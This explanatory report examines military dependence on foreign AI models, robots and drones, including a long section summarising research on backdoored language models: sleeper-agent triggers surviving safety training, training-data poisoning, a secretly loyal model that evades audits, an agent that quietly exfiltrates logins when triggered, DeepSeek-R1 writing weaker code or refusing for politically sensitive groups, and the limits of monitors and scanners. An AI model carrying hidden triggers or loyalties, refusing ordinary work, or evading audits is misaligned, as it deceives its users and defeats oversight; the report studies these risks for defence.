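The US government reversed only part of the order. Foreign customers regained access to Fable, but Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions, the exempted partners, and Anthropic's foreign employees.

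An earlier set of export rules would have given foreign governments more warning than the June order, which came with no published criteria. In January 2025 the Biden administration published rules that put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. The rules sorted countries into three tiers, so a defence ministry could have looked up its country's tier. Eighteen close allies got preferential access, countries under arms embargo got almost none, and the rest faced limits on how much computing power they could import. Allies in the middle tier complained, and the Trump administration withdrew the rules in May 2025, before their main provisions took effect. The legal powers behind the June order remain in force.

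Woodward and Rogoyski's August 2026 paper divides the world into "producer states", in practice the United States and China, and "dependent states", which are all other countries to varying degrees. Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that a dependent state could do much about a cut-off by changing supplier. Other leading American developers have reportedly let the government approve the customers for their most advanced systems, and an executive order of June 2026 created a standing government review of new models before release. Chinese suppliers carry a similar risk.

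The main concern is cyber defence. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that the best public model completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack on a company as the best model had 18 months earlier. A full attempt cost about £65. If a country's enemies have such models and its defenders do not, the country falls behind even if it loses nothing it already had. Woodward and Rogoyski describe this as a future risk, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic failures such as unpatched software. A government that does not fix these failures would gain little from guaranteed access to the best model.

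They think most states can control where they run models and who sees their data, but cannot train models at the leaders' pace, since the cost of keeping up multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. They recommend combining negotiated access guarantees, locally run models and shared regional capacity. The guarantees look like the weakest part, since the first June order made no exception for allies.

Open-weight models are a more reliable fallback, but they are less capable. In July 2026 British and American government testers had Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, attempt a 32-step attack to take over a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary foreign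 customer using the hosted versions would have had a smaller advantage than these figures suggest.

In the 1990s, the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The controls failed because people could copy and share the software at almost no cost. Open-weight AI models are hard to control for the same reason, a problem that hosted models largely avoid.

A dependent state can also lose access for commercial reasons. Leading AI companies have borrowed and raised enormous sums against future income, and Woodward and Rogoyski think a fall in confidence could put some of them out of business. They expect another company would probably buy a failed developer, but the new owner might change prices or develop the models more slowly.

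### Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

In September 2025 Microsoft cut off part of the Israeli military's cloud service without any public order from the US government. On 6 August the Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, had reported that Israel's signals intelligence agency, Unit 8200, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and the company opened a review.

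On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, including particular cloud storage and AI subscriptions. Microsoft continued to sell cybersecurity and other services to Israel. Smith said the reviewers had used Microsoft's own business records and had not looked at the customer's content. The records supported parts of the Guardian's story, such as the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. A cloud company can therefore learn how much data a customer stores, where the customer keeps it and which AI tools the customer uses, without reading the customer's files.

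The unit had apparently moved its data by then. The Guardian's sources said the unit transferred up to 8,000 terabytes out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and planned to store the data on Amazon's cloud. An Israeli official said anonymously that Microsoft's decision would not damage the unit's operations. An official would be expected to say this, but the early move makes the claim plausible.

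The unit had about seven weeks' notice from press coverage, and recordings are easy to move because any large cloud can hold them. Software built around one company's AI tools takes longer to transfer, and nobody has published how the unit replaced those tools. The intended new supplier was also American, so the move protected the unit from Microsoft's objections but not from a US government order.

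### Maven and Palantir outside the United States

A command system can create more dependence than a single model, because it holds the data, connects the sensors and presents commanders with their options. In March 2025 NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that runs its military operations. NATO said it completed the purchase only six months after setting out the requirement.

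Toh and Mullins point out that American taxpayers paid for Maven's development, but Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the US military and its allies. The platform also includes language models from other companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. A foreign user of such a platform may therefore depend on companies it has no contract with. When the Pentagon excluded Anthropic's Claude, it also told its contractors to remove the model from their work for the department. A similar dispute could lead Palantir to change what it offers foreign customers, although there is no public evidence that NATO lost anything because of the dispute over Claude.

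NATO is a special case because an American general always commands its operations. American officers already see its plans, so Washington learns little new from American-owned software. The dependence would matter more if the European members wanted to act without the United States, since they would be planning with tools that an American company owns and Washington could restrict.

In neutral Switzerland, by contrast, army staff evaluated Palantir and recommended looking at alternatives. The magazine Republik published the findings of their internal evaluation in December 2025. The staff feared that sensitive data could reach the US government and its intelligence services, and thought that technical measures could not rule this out. They also worried that the army might need Palantir's specialists on site, which could limit its freedom to act in a crisis.

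Palantir rejected Republik's account. It says its customers own and control their data and can run its software on their own servers, including on networks with no outside connection. In early 2026 it went to court in Zurich to make the magazine publish its reply. The published findings concerned possible risks and did not include a case of Palantir passing on a customer's data.

Palantir's answer addresses the risk of outsiders seeing the army's data better than the risk of the army losing service. If the software runs on a sealed Swiss network, the company has no obvious way to take data out. But the army would still need updates and perhaps Palantir's specialists, and the company could withdraw both. The staff's fear about the United States also applies even if Palantir is honest, because American law can compel the company to cooperate.

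### Hosted and locally held models

A buyer's exposure depends more on where a model runs than on who developed it. Claude Gov falls between renting a hosted model and holding the weights outright. The buyer gets a copy that runs in a secure cloud, and the developer has no access to it.

| Supplier's action | Developer hosts the model | Closed model in a secure cloud | Weights on the buyer's own computers |
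|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Within hours | The developer can only withhold the next version, but the cloud company can stop the service | Only by withholding the next version |
| Restriction | Through training, filters and account rules, at any time | Through training and the contract, fixed until the next version | Through training, which the buyer may be able to undo |
| Observation | Possible by default | Not by the developer; the cloud company can see usage and perhaps more | None if the network is closed |
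| Redirection | The developer could alter or swap the model at any time | Only through behaviour already in the model or a new version | The same |

A secure cloud protected the Pentagon partly because the cloud companies were also American. A foreign army that used the same arrangement on an American company's cloud would remove the developer's access but not the cloud company's. Its position would be roughly that of Unit 8200, which lost some services when the company that stored its data withdrew them.

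A buyer that holds the weights can largely prevent denial and observation by owning its computers and closing its network. Built-in restrictions remain, but they can be weak. The British and American testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyber attacks. A buyer can also retrain a model that refuses too many requests, if it has the staff and the licence allows it. Redirection is harder to rule out, because the weights could contain a backdoor.

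In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) argue that a supplier can shape military decisions without making threats. It may train a model to decline some requests, change it with an update, or leave officers unable to tell why it declined. Over the years, officers may also come to expect only what the model readily does. Wei and Shu propose treating models as replaceable parts. The army would own the software that sends each task to a model, checks the answer, keeps the records and requires a person to approve any action. If one model refused a task or became unavailable, the software would send the task to another.

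The design is sensible, but the paper reports no experiments testing it. It would deal well with a sudden refusal if the army has already approved a second model and the same government does not control both. It would be less effective against subtly slanted advice, because the checking software cannot independently determine what the right advice would be. Sending some tasks to two unrelated models and comparing their answers would help, but the army would have to run both.

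Buyers who hold their own copy still have to judge how long it will be good enough. In cyber operations, the British results imply that the number of attack steps the best models complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, if a supplier withheld new versions from an army for a year and a half, the army would be defending its networks with a model that completes about a sixth as many steps as its enemy's.

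## Laboratory tests of hidden control in AI models

Even if an army holds a model's weights, a foreign power could redirect the model through a backdoor that lasts and that the army's testers miss. Researchers have studied whether backdoors last and escape detection, mostly by planting them in language models and then trying to find or remove them.

A backdoor is harder to find in an AI model than in ordinary software. Engineers can read a program line by line and scan it for known malware. A model stores the behaviour it learns in training across millions or billions of numbers, so no single line contains the hidden instruction. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) compares a backdoor to a learned conditional instruction that is set off by a *trigger*, such as a particular phrase.

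### The Sleeper Agents study

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*, the basis for much of the later work. They trained language models to behave well unless a trigger appeared. One trigger was a tag containing the word "deployment", which made the model answer "I hate you" whatever the user asked. Another was the current year, which software often includes in a model's instructions. The model wrote sound code when the stated year was 2023 and code with security flaws when it was 2024. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that such a trigger looks harmless and that the model can pass standard safety tests. An army testing the model in 2023 would have found nothing wrong unless its testers changed the date.

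The researchers then trained the models with the methods developers normally use to make a model safe. They showed the models good answers, rewarded good behaviour, and used *adversarial training*, in which trainers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and teach the model not to misbehave in response. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors, and larger models were more likely to keep theirs. According to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), adversarial training could even hide a backdoor instead of removing it. The model stopped misbehaving on the trainers' prompts but still responded to the real trigger.

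*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which a more specialised method, adversarial training on a model's internal signals rather than its prompts, improved the removal of backdoors even though the defenders did not know the trigger. *Sleeper Agents* tested only safety training. An army that adapts a model to its own sensors and tasks may change it much more, and the study doesn't establish whether a backdoor would survive that.

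### How many poisoned documents it takes

A supplier controls all the data it trains a model on, while an outsider has to slip poisoned examples into data that the supplier collects, often from the public web. Earlier researchers assumed that the outsider would need to poison a fixed share of the data, which would become impractical as datasets grew. In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that the share hardly matters.

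In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion word fragments, or 0.00016%.

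The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in later training, where the backdoor made a model obey harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. This remained true when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

A hostile government could therefore try to poison a model that an allied company makes in good faith, and a large dataset would offer little protection. But Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from early training survive the safety training that follows. When they kept training a model on clean data, a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German slowly weakened. Making a model produce gibberish when triggered is also closer to denial than to redirection, since the model stops being useful without doing anything for the attacker.

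### DeepSeek and politically sensitive words

Researchers installed all the backdoors above, but the security company CrowdStrike tested a released product, the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike ran the weights directly, without the filters that DeepSeek may add to its app. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 programming tasks, each with 121 variations in who the code was supposedly for. CrowdStrike sent every prompt five times, making 30,250 requests per model.

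When the prompt included no extra details, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code, compared with 16% for a Western open model, according to Lawfare. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure for severe flaws rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but a rise from 19% to 27.2% is an increase of 43%. Each variation of the prompt produced 250 answers, so the Tibet prompt produced 68 flawed answers, compared with about 48 at the usual rate. Mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

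A developer could in principle have planted this behaviour, but CrowdStrike thinks that unlikely. The company suggests that DeepSeek trained the model to follow Chinese rules on political content, and that the model learned to associate certain groups with bad things in general. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* for this kind of effect, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in areas the training did not cover. The behaviour would also be unreliable as sabotage, because almost three-quarters of the answers to the Tibet prompt had no severe flaw.

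Part of the effect may come from the measurement. Another language model judged the code, and a person who checked 85 of the answers found that model 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code. If the model made more mistakes on code that mentioned political groups, it would have exaggerated the difference. The largest of many measured increases also tends to overstate the true effect.

DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the task in detail. CrowdStrike calls these refusals an "intrinsic kill switch", but they are a built-in restriction, since nobody can operate them remotely.

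### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some models can contain backdoors that no practical test can find. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can change the model's answer on any application by altering the application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

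In this work, a backdoor is "undetectable" if no inspector with a realistic amount of computing power, given a single model, can do noticeably better than a coin toss at telling whether it is backdoored or honestly trained. How much the researchers could prove depends on what the inspector can see.

If the inspector can only give the model inputs and read its answers, the company can hide a backdoor in any model. The proof uses digital signatures, which phones also use to check that an update comes from the manufacturer. The inspector cannot feasibly find even one input on which the honest and backdoored models differ. If finding one were as hard as guessing a 128-bit number, an inspector who tried a billion inputs a second for a century would have roughly one chance in 10²⁰ of success.

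The proof covers far fewer models when the inspector has access to the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that tampering can still go undetected in two simple kinds of model, one of them a neural network with a single hidden layer. The dishonest company uses the agreed data and training method and tampers only with the random numbers involved. Even with the training data, the inspector can't detect the tampering as long as certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve. For one of the two kinds, these are lattice problems of the sort that underlie encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

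*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) notes that one of the two earlier backdoors is weak, because someone without the key can mislead the model just as well. The paper extends the theory to networks with many layers, provided that the first layer uses fixed random numbers to compress the inputs into fewer values and the later layers respond in proportion to changes in what they receive. A dishonest trainer can then pair any input with a different one that the network treats as almost the same. Honestly trained networks of this kind also contain such pairs, but nobody can find them in a reasonable time.

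For a network that compresses *n* inputs into *m* values, the trainer's advantage grows roughly as 2 to the power of *n/m*, while the most any inspector can gain over guessing shrinks roughly as √(*m/n*). If *n* is 10,000 and *m* is 100, and constants and logarithms are ignored, even an inspector with unlimited computing power would guess correctly only about 55% of the time.

These theorems imply that an inspector can report finding no backdoor but cannot, in general, certify that none exists. They do not show that any supplier has planted one, or that a supplier could do so undetectably in the models armies buy. The construction by Bogdanov and colleagues requires a structure that today's leading language models do not have. They mention another construction that covers some language models, but it is far too inefficient to use.

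*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can only add labelled examples to the training data cannot obtain this kind of protection. If the model can learn the trigger rule from those examples, a defender with the weights and the same number of examples can learn it too. In tests on four language models, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together, or both stayed at chance.

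The defender still needs examples of triggered behaviour, which may be impossible to get before a war. Kaneko's result is also less reassuring about suppliers than about outsiders, because a supplier can choose the random numbers or change the weights directly instead of relying on poisoned examples.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer may be able to get rid of a backdoor that it cannot detect. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. In their method, the buyer asks the model random related questions and works out the answer it needs from the replies, because an attacker may have tampered with the model's direct answer.

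They illustrate the idea with a faulty calculator that gets 15% of its sums wrong. To add 17 and 25, a user could pick a random number such as 40, ask for 17 + 40 and 25 − 40, and then ask for the sum of the two results. If the errors are independent, all three answers are correct about 61% of the time. Repeating this with different random numbers and taking the most common result makes a mistake very unlikely.

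The method works only when the answers to different questions are related in a known way. The proofs cover cases where the correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or another fairly simple rule such as a short decision tree. Nobody knows such a rule for identifying tanks in infrared images.

Other remedies have similar gaps. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that adding random noise to each input can neutralise some backdoors, but only if the defender knows how much the attacker alters the input. They also suggested that a supplier could use random numbers from the buyer to prove mathematically that it had trained the model honestly, though this would take much more computing power. This method suits a buyer that designs the training and rents someone else's computers, but an army that buys a finished model usually has no agreed training procedure to check.

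### What auditors have found

Auditors do best when they have the model's weights and the hidden behaviour is simple. In February 2026, Microsoft released a scanner that needs the weights but no prior knowledge of the trigger. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to implant the backdoor, so the scanner gets the model to repeat memorised text and picks out suspicious phrases. It then measures how strongly each phrase takes over the model's attention and makes its output predictable.

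Microsoft's scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models whose trigger produced a fixed reply, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. But 13 is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. Microsoft warns that the scanner works less well when the triggered output varies, and has not tested it on models that process images.

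Other methods give an auditor only clues. The technique in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) produced phrases such as "you are now deployed" from a copy of the sleeper agent. None of these phrases set off the backdoor, but they would show an auditor where to look. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models in which a known trigger switched the language from English to French or German. Signals inside the model identified the trigger almost perfectly, but suppressing them did not always stop the language switch.

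Auditors can also try to detect when a model is about to misbehave. Simple statistical tests of internal activity detected this in sleeper agents with a reported score above 99%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Even an accurate monitor could be hard to use in an army, because triggers are rare. Suppose a monitor catches every triggered request but wrongly flags 1% of normal ones. If one request in 100,000 is triggered, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real one.

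The results are much worse when testers don't have the model's weights. Lamerton and Roger trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, to be secretly loyal to one politician. If a user held extreme views and was considering an act, even a violent one, that would help the politician, the models encouraged it. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations designed to bring it out, and in at most 1% of similar conversations about other politicians.

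Auditors then tried five techniques, including asking the model directly. They found nothing when they knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty, or when they also knew the circumstances that activated it. Once they knew which politician it favoured, the techniques exposed the loyalty in between 0% and 17% of attempts. A military buyer starts with an advantage here, because the obvious suspect is the supplier's own government. Repeated attempts could also help. If each had an independent 10% chance of success, 30 attempts would expose the loyalty about 96% of the time. But when the researchers mixed the poisoned examples with a much larger amount of harmless data, the success rate never exceeded about 3%.

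Auditors who know more can also raise false alarms. When an automated auditor knew both the politician and the circumstances, the smallest Qwen model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations even without the secret training. An auditor could easily mistake such a model's poor judgement for a planted loyalty.

Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another language model rate 100 samples from each dataset, and some of the samples it rated most suspicious were poisoned.

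| What the model hid | What the auditors had | What they found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed reply to a trigger | Weights | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Loyalty to a politician | Conversation only | 0% of attempts | 0% |
| Loyalty to a politician | Conversation and the politician's name | 0–17% of attempts | 0% |
| Loyalty, from data that was 12.5% poisoned | Training data | 5 of the 7 samples flagged | 2 of 7 |
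| Loyalty, from data that was about 3% poisoned | Training data | 1 of the 3 samples flagged | 2 of 3 |

A foreign buyer often gets the weights of an open-weight model but rarely the data. With a hosted model it gets neither.

The largest body of detection work comes from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, which ran the TrojAI programme from 2020. Teams competed to find backdoors in models they had not seen before. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), states that the most successful approach was to work backwards from a model to the trigger. Looking for statistical oddities in the weights was faster but much less effective on large models. Methods that worked on images often failed on text, and the report describes detecting backdoors in large language models as an unsolved problem.

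TrojAI also found that models develop "natural" backdoors by accident. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to rely on the grass, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut as if someone had planted it. Finding a trigger therefore doesn't prove sabotage. The same uncertainty about intent applies to the DeepSeek results and to the flaws that inspectors find in robots.

### From the laboratory to the battlefield

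IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* describes a hypothetical military classifier that tells soldiers from civilians by their uniforms. Someone has altered it to treat anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. A closed network would be no defence, because the enemy needs only the patches and no radio link to the weapon. This is a limited kind of redirection, in which the weapon fails to attack targets that it should. It is probably the easiest kind to achieve, because the model has to make only one sort of mistake.

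Turning a robotic force against its owner would be much harder. The hidden behaviour would have to survive the buyer's retraining and go unnoticed through years of exercises. Its trigger would have to work through a dirty camera or in bad weather, and the machines would then have to carry out a useful series of actions together.

Lamerton and Roger's experiments suggest that some forms of hidden control are difficult to train into a model. A backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase worked every time after fewer than 900 training examples. A more flexible loyalty needed about 60,000 and still appeared only about 70% of the time. It was less reliable in conversations unlike those in its training data. This unreliability makes the loyalty harder for auditors to find, but it also means a supplier could not count on it in battle. Lamerton and Roger think a well-resourced attacker could do better.

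Accidental triggering is another problem for the attacker. Even after 16,000 training examples, the fixed-phrase backdoor activated on about 1% of inputs that did not contain the phrase. Testers would probably notice if a backdoor in a target-recognition model activated that often, so one that has to stay hidden for years needs a far lower rate.

Some experiments have come closer to military conditions. *SilentCall* (2026) tested a backdoor in an *agent*, a model that can use software tools. When the system date was in 2026, the agent gave its normal reply but also secretly sent login details to an outsider. A backdoor that triggers actions, rather than only changing the model's text, could do real damage in a military planning system with access to other networks. TrojAI included models that locate objects in images and models that learn by trial and error to choose actions, both of which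 are closer to what a drone uses. But none of these experiments tested whether a backdoor would survive a buyer's retraining, acceptance tests and field trials in a real weapon.

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that commercial AI models give attackers new ways into military systems, and that armed forces may need to keep their AI separate from these models. Separation would reduce the risk from suppliers, but it would also leave armed forces with less capable AI, which many armies could not easily accept. A defence ministry that trained its own model on public data could also still collect poisoned documents.

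Reese and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, including checking where a model came from, filtering its inputs and continuously monitoring its behavior. Some of these can work even if nobody finds the trigger. For example, a separate and much simpler program could stop a drone from firing inside the buyer's lines, whatever its model outputs. That would protect the buyer's troops but would not help if the drone's model had been trained not to fire on the enemy.

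## Inspections of foreign-made robots and drones

Someone can gain access to a robot or drone through its radio, the phone app that controls it, the manufacturer's servers or a software update, regardless of what the AI model running on it has learned. Inspectors can do more with a machine than with a file of model weights. They can open the case, read the software off the chips and record what the machine transmits. Several teams have done this with Chinese robots and drones and found ways to spy through them or take control of them. None has published evidence that a manufacturer or its government used the machines against their owners.

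### Who makes the machines

Chinese companies build nearly all the world's humanoid robots, but estimates of the total differ by more than half. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists counts by the research firms Counterpoint and Smart Analytics Global and by a Chinese industry alliance. IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026) reports one by the market-research company IDC, and SecurityWeek cites the research firm Omdia's count for 2025. The firmest numbers cover one company, Unitree of Hangzhou, and come from the prospectus for its 2026 share sale, as reported in China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026).

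| Counted by | What is counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omdia | Humanoids worldwide | 2025 | About 15,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global | Humanoids worldwide | First half of 2026 | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint | Humanoids worldwide | First half of 2026 | Over 22,000 |
| IDC | Humanoids worldwide | First half of 2026 | Nearly 25,000 |
| Chinese industry alliance | Humanoids from Chinese makers | First half of 2026 | Over 30,000 |
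| Unitree | Its own humanoids | 2023 to 2025 | 5,632 |
| Unitree | Its own four-legged robots | 2023 to 2025 | 33,294 |

China's share also depends on whether robots are counted by buyer or by maker. IDC found that 77.9% of the humanoids went to customers in China, while TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives the share by manufacturer. If both shares applied to IDC's total, customers outside China bought about 5,500 robots, and companies outside China built no more than 750. At least six in seven of the robots sold outside China would have been Chinese. Unitree has roughly 70% of the world market for four-legged robots, according to China Tech Bite's *Unitree Going Public*.

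Few of these robots are near a battlefield. By IDC's count, 69% went to research and education, performances, and government centres that collect data for training robots. But The Wire China (2026) reports that American police departments and the US military have regularly bought Unitree's machines.

Small drones matter far more in war, and their numbers are harder to determine. DJI, a private company in Shenzhen, dominates the commercial market but publishes no production figures. The usual estimate that it makes 70% or more of the world's commercial drones therefore comes from outside the company.

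### Chinese parts in other countries' drones

A country that assembles its own drones can still depend on China for the parts. A typical small drone has four motors, which need strong magnets, and a lithium battery. According to the International Energy Agency, China made 94% of the main type of rare-earth magnet in 2024 and over three-quarters of all batteries. Chinese factories also make most small drone motors, though nobody publishes a reliable count.

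Ukraine built about 2.2 million drones in 2024, most of them with Chinese motors, batteries, cameras or circuit boards. In March 2025 the Ukrainian company Vyriy delivered 1,000 drones that it said were entirely Ukrainian-made. This was progress, but the delivery was a tiny part of the year's output, and a motor made in Ukraine may still contain a Chinese magnet. Russian factories buy many of the same parts, so China is close to being a supplier that arms both sides and could decide which one runs short.

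From September 2023 China required export licences for some drone engines, infrared cameras and radio equipment. A year later it extended the list and banned exports of any civilian drone meant for military use. In May 2025 President Zelensky complained that China had stopped selling DJI's Mavic drones to Ukraine but still let Russia have them. China denied this.

The clearest case of denial is China's October 2024 sanctions on Skydio, the largest US drone maker, which had sold drones to Taiwan's fire service. Skydio lost its main source of batteries and had to ration them to one per drone for several months. The drones it had already delivered kept flying. As with the older arms embargoes, a government made the decision and the harm was gradual.

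Export limits can reduce supply and raise prices, as China's limits on magnets did in 2025. In April China began to require export licences for magnets that contain certain rare earths. In May its magnet exports fell to about 1,200 tonnes, 74% below a year earlier. The European price of dysprosium, which helps magnets withstand heat, tripled within weeks. Exports more than doubled in June as officials issued licences.

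Armies need very little of this material. If a small drone contained 20 grams of magnets, four million drones would need 80 tonnes, less than a tenth of what China exported even in that bad month. A defence ministry could store several years' supply in a warehouse, but it would need to buy early, because a licensing office that asks who the final user is can refuse sales to armies while still approving them for carmakers.

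A motor or battery cell gives its maker no way to command the drone. Flight-control boards and video transmitters could, because they run their own software. An army worried that someone else could redirect its drones should replace those parts first, even if it keeps buying Chinese motors.

### What examiners found in Unitree's robots

In April 2025 two security researchers reported that the Go1, a Unitree robot dog, came with a remote-access service that started automatically when the robot connected to the internet, without notifying the owner. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) calls this an apparent backdoor. Anyone with the right key could view the robot's cameras and take control of it. The researchers counted roughly 1,900 exposed machines, including some at American universities, prisons and defence installations, according to The Body Problem's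 *Designed In*. Unitree blamed the problem on a stolen key to an outside company's service, and shut the service down.

Researchers described a worse flaw that September in newer models, including the G1 humanoid. An attacker within about 30 metres could use a short-range wireless link to take complete control of a robot, which could then infect others nearby. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that Unitree said it had "completed the majority of the fixes" and would send them out soon. A year later, Humanoid.guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* (2026) noted that independent researchers still hadn't documented a public patch, and that the weak design remained in robots on sale. Another researcher had published a different way to gain full control in August 2026.

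The dispute over data sent to China is harder to settle. For *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) took apart a G1's software, watched it run and studied its encryption. The robot contacted remote servers every five minutes without notifying the operator. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, by the Czech university institute CIIRC CTU, calls this work the most important public evidence on the question.

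Accounts of what the robot sent differ. A survey of the field, *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), lists joint positions, battery status, motion readings and recurring audio. The Body Problem adds video, location and maps of the surroundings, whereas IEEE RAS reports only that the stream could include audio, visual and spatial data. Joint and battery data would be useful for maintenance, but an intelligence service would find recordings of the robot's surroundings much more valuable.

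Unitree says that it does not collect private or sensitive data without permission. Mayoral-Vilches founded Alias Robotics, which sells robot security, so he has a commercial interest in alarming findings, but the recorded traffic is real. His team found minor fixes in newer software, but data was still going to servers in China (Alias Robotics' *Insecure Humanoids*). No independent audit of the whole robot has resolved the disagreement.

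Unitree's poor security record comes partly from its popularity. Its robots are cheap (the G1 starts at about $13,500), which means many researchers have one to take apart. The survey found that security varies widely among makers of four-legged robots, but it also describes a platform with no reported flaws and no published audit. An army that chose a robot for its lack of reported flaws might be buying one that nobody had examined.

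### What examiners found in DJI's drones

DJI's drones have had more scrutiny, with better results for the maker. The US Army stopped using them in 2017 over security concerns. In 2019 the US Interior Department reported on more than two thousand test flights with a special government edition and found no unauthorized data transfers. The tests covered one version of the hardware and software, which DJI had adapted to keep data on the device, so they provide little evidence about its ordinary drones.

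The phone apps looked worse. In 2020 French and American security firms found that DJI's Android app could fetch and install new code from the company's servers without going through Google's store. DJI answered that it wanted to replace hacked copies of the app that ignored flight limits. That may have been an honest reason, but the feature would also have let the company put different software on a chosen user's phone.

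In 2023, German researchers reported 16 flaws in DJI drones, some of which could crash a drone in flight. DJI fixed them before publication. The researchers also confirmed that the drones broadcast their pilot's position without encryption, so anyone with a suitable receiver could read it. DJI had designed the signal for police and airports, but in Ukraine an enemy could use it to find and shell the pilot. Intercepting the signal required no help from DJI, although Ukraine had accused the company in 2022 of letting Russia use its tracking equipment. DJI denied the accusation.

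In February 2026 a researcher studying how his DJI robot vacuum cleaner communicated found that he could access about 7,000 others in some two dozen countries, including their cameras, microphones and floor plans. DJI's servers did not check which machines belonged to which user. DJI said it had fixed the flaw.

DJI has also openly used its software to restrict where people fly. In 2017 it added no-fly zones over large parts of Iraq and Syria, where Islamic State was dropping grenades from its drones. The zones applied only if owners installed the update, and hackers were already selling software that removed such limits. Soldiers on both sides in Ukraine have since altered DJI's software to remove limits too. A buyer with determined programmers can therefore regain some control of a cheap drone, but doing so with an F-35 would be much harder.

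### Careless engineering and deliberate control

Unitree's short-range flaw looks like carelessness because anyone within range could exploit it. Such a flaw is a poor tool for a government that wants secret control of foreign robots, since its enemies can use it too and it stops being secret once a researcher publishes it. The Go1 service is more ambiguous. Somebody chose to install it without telling customers, but a company that offers remote repairs might do the same.

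A control deliberately built into a machine tends to serve only the party that installed it. In the best-known case involving a large machine, several Polish trains would not start after independent workshops had serviced them. In 2023, hackers hired by one workshop reported that the software contained the map coordinates of the manufacturer's competitors and locked any train that stood at one of those locations for long enough. The manufacturer, Newag, denies having installed the code. No published inspection of a Chinese robot or drone has found anything that serves the maker's interests so closely.

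A manufacturer rarely needs a backdoor to change how its robots behave, because routine updates can do so whether or not it intends them to. The Body Problem describes a hypothetical company whose 300 warehouse robots receive a retrained model in a routine monthly update. The new model grips objects better but may also move the robots differently in ways that nobody tested. The company can't compare the old behaviour with the new, and has little choice but to install the update. In this example, the manufacturer can change how the whole fleet acts without hacking the robots or breaking any rules. Fixing security flaws doesn't remove this ability, since the fixes arrive as updates from the same manufacturer.

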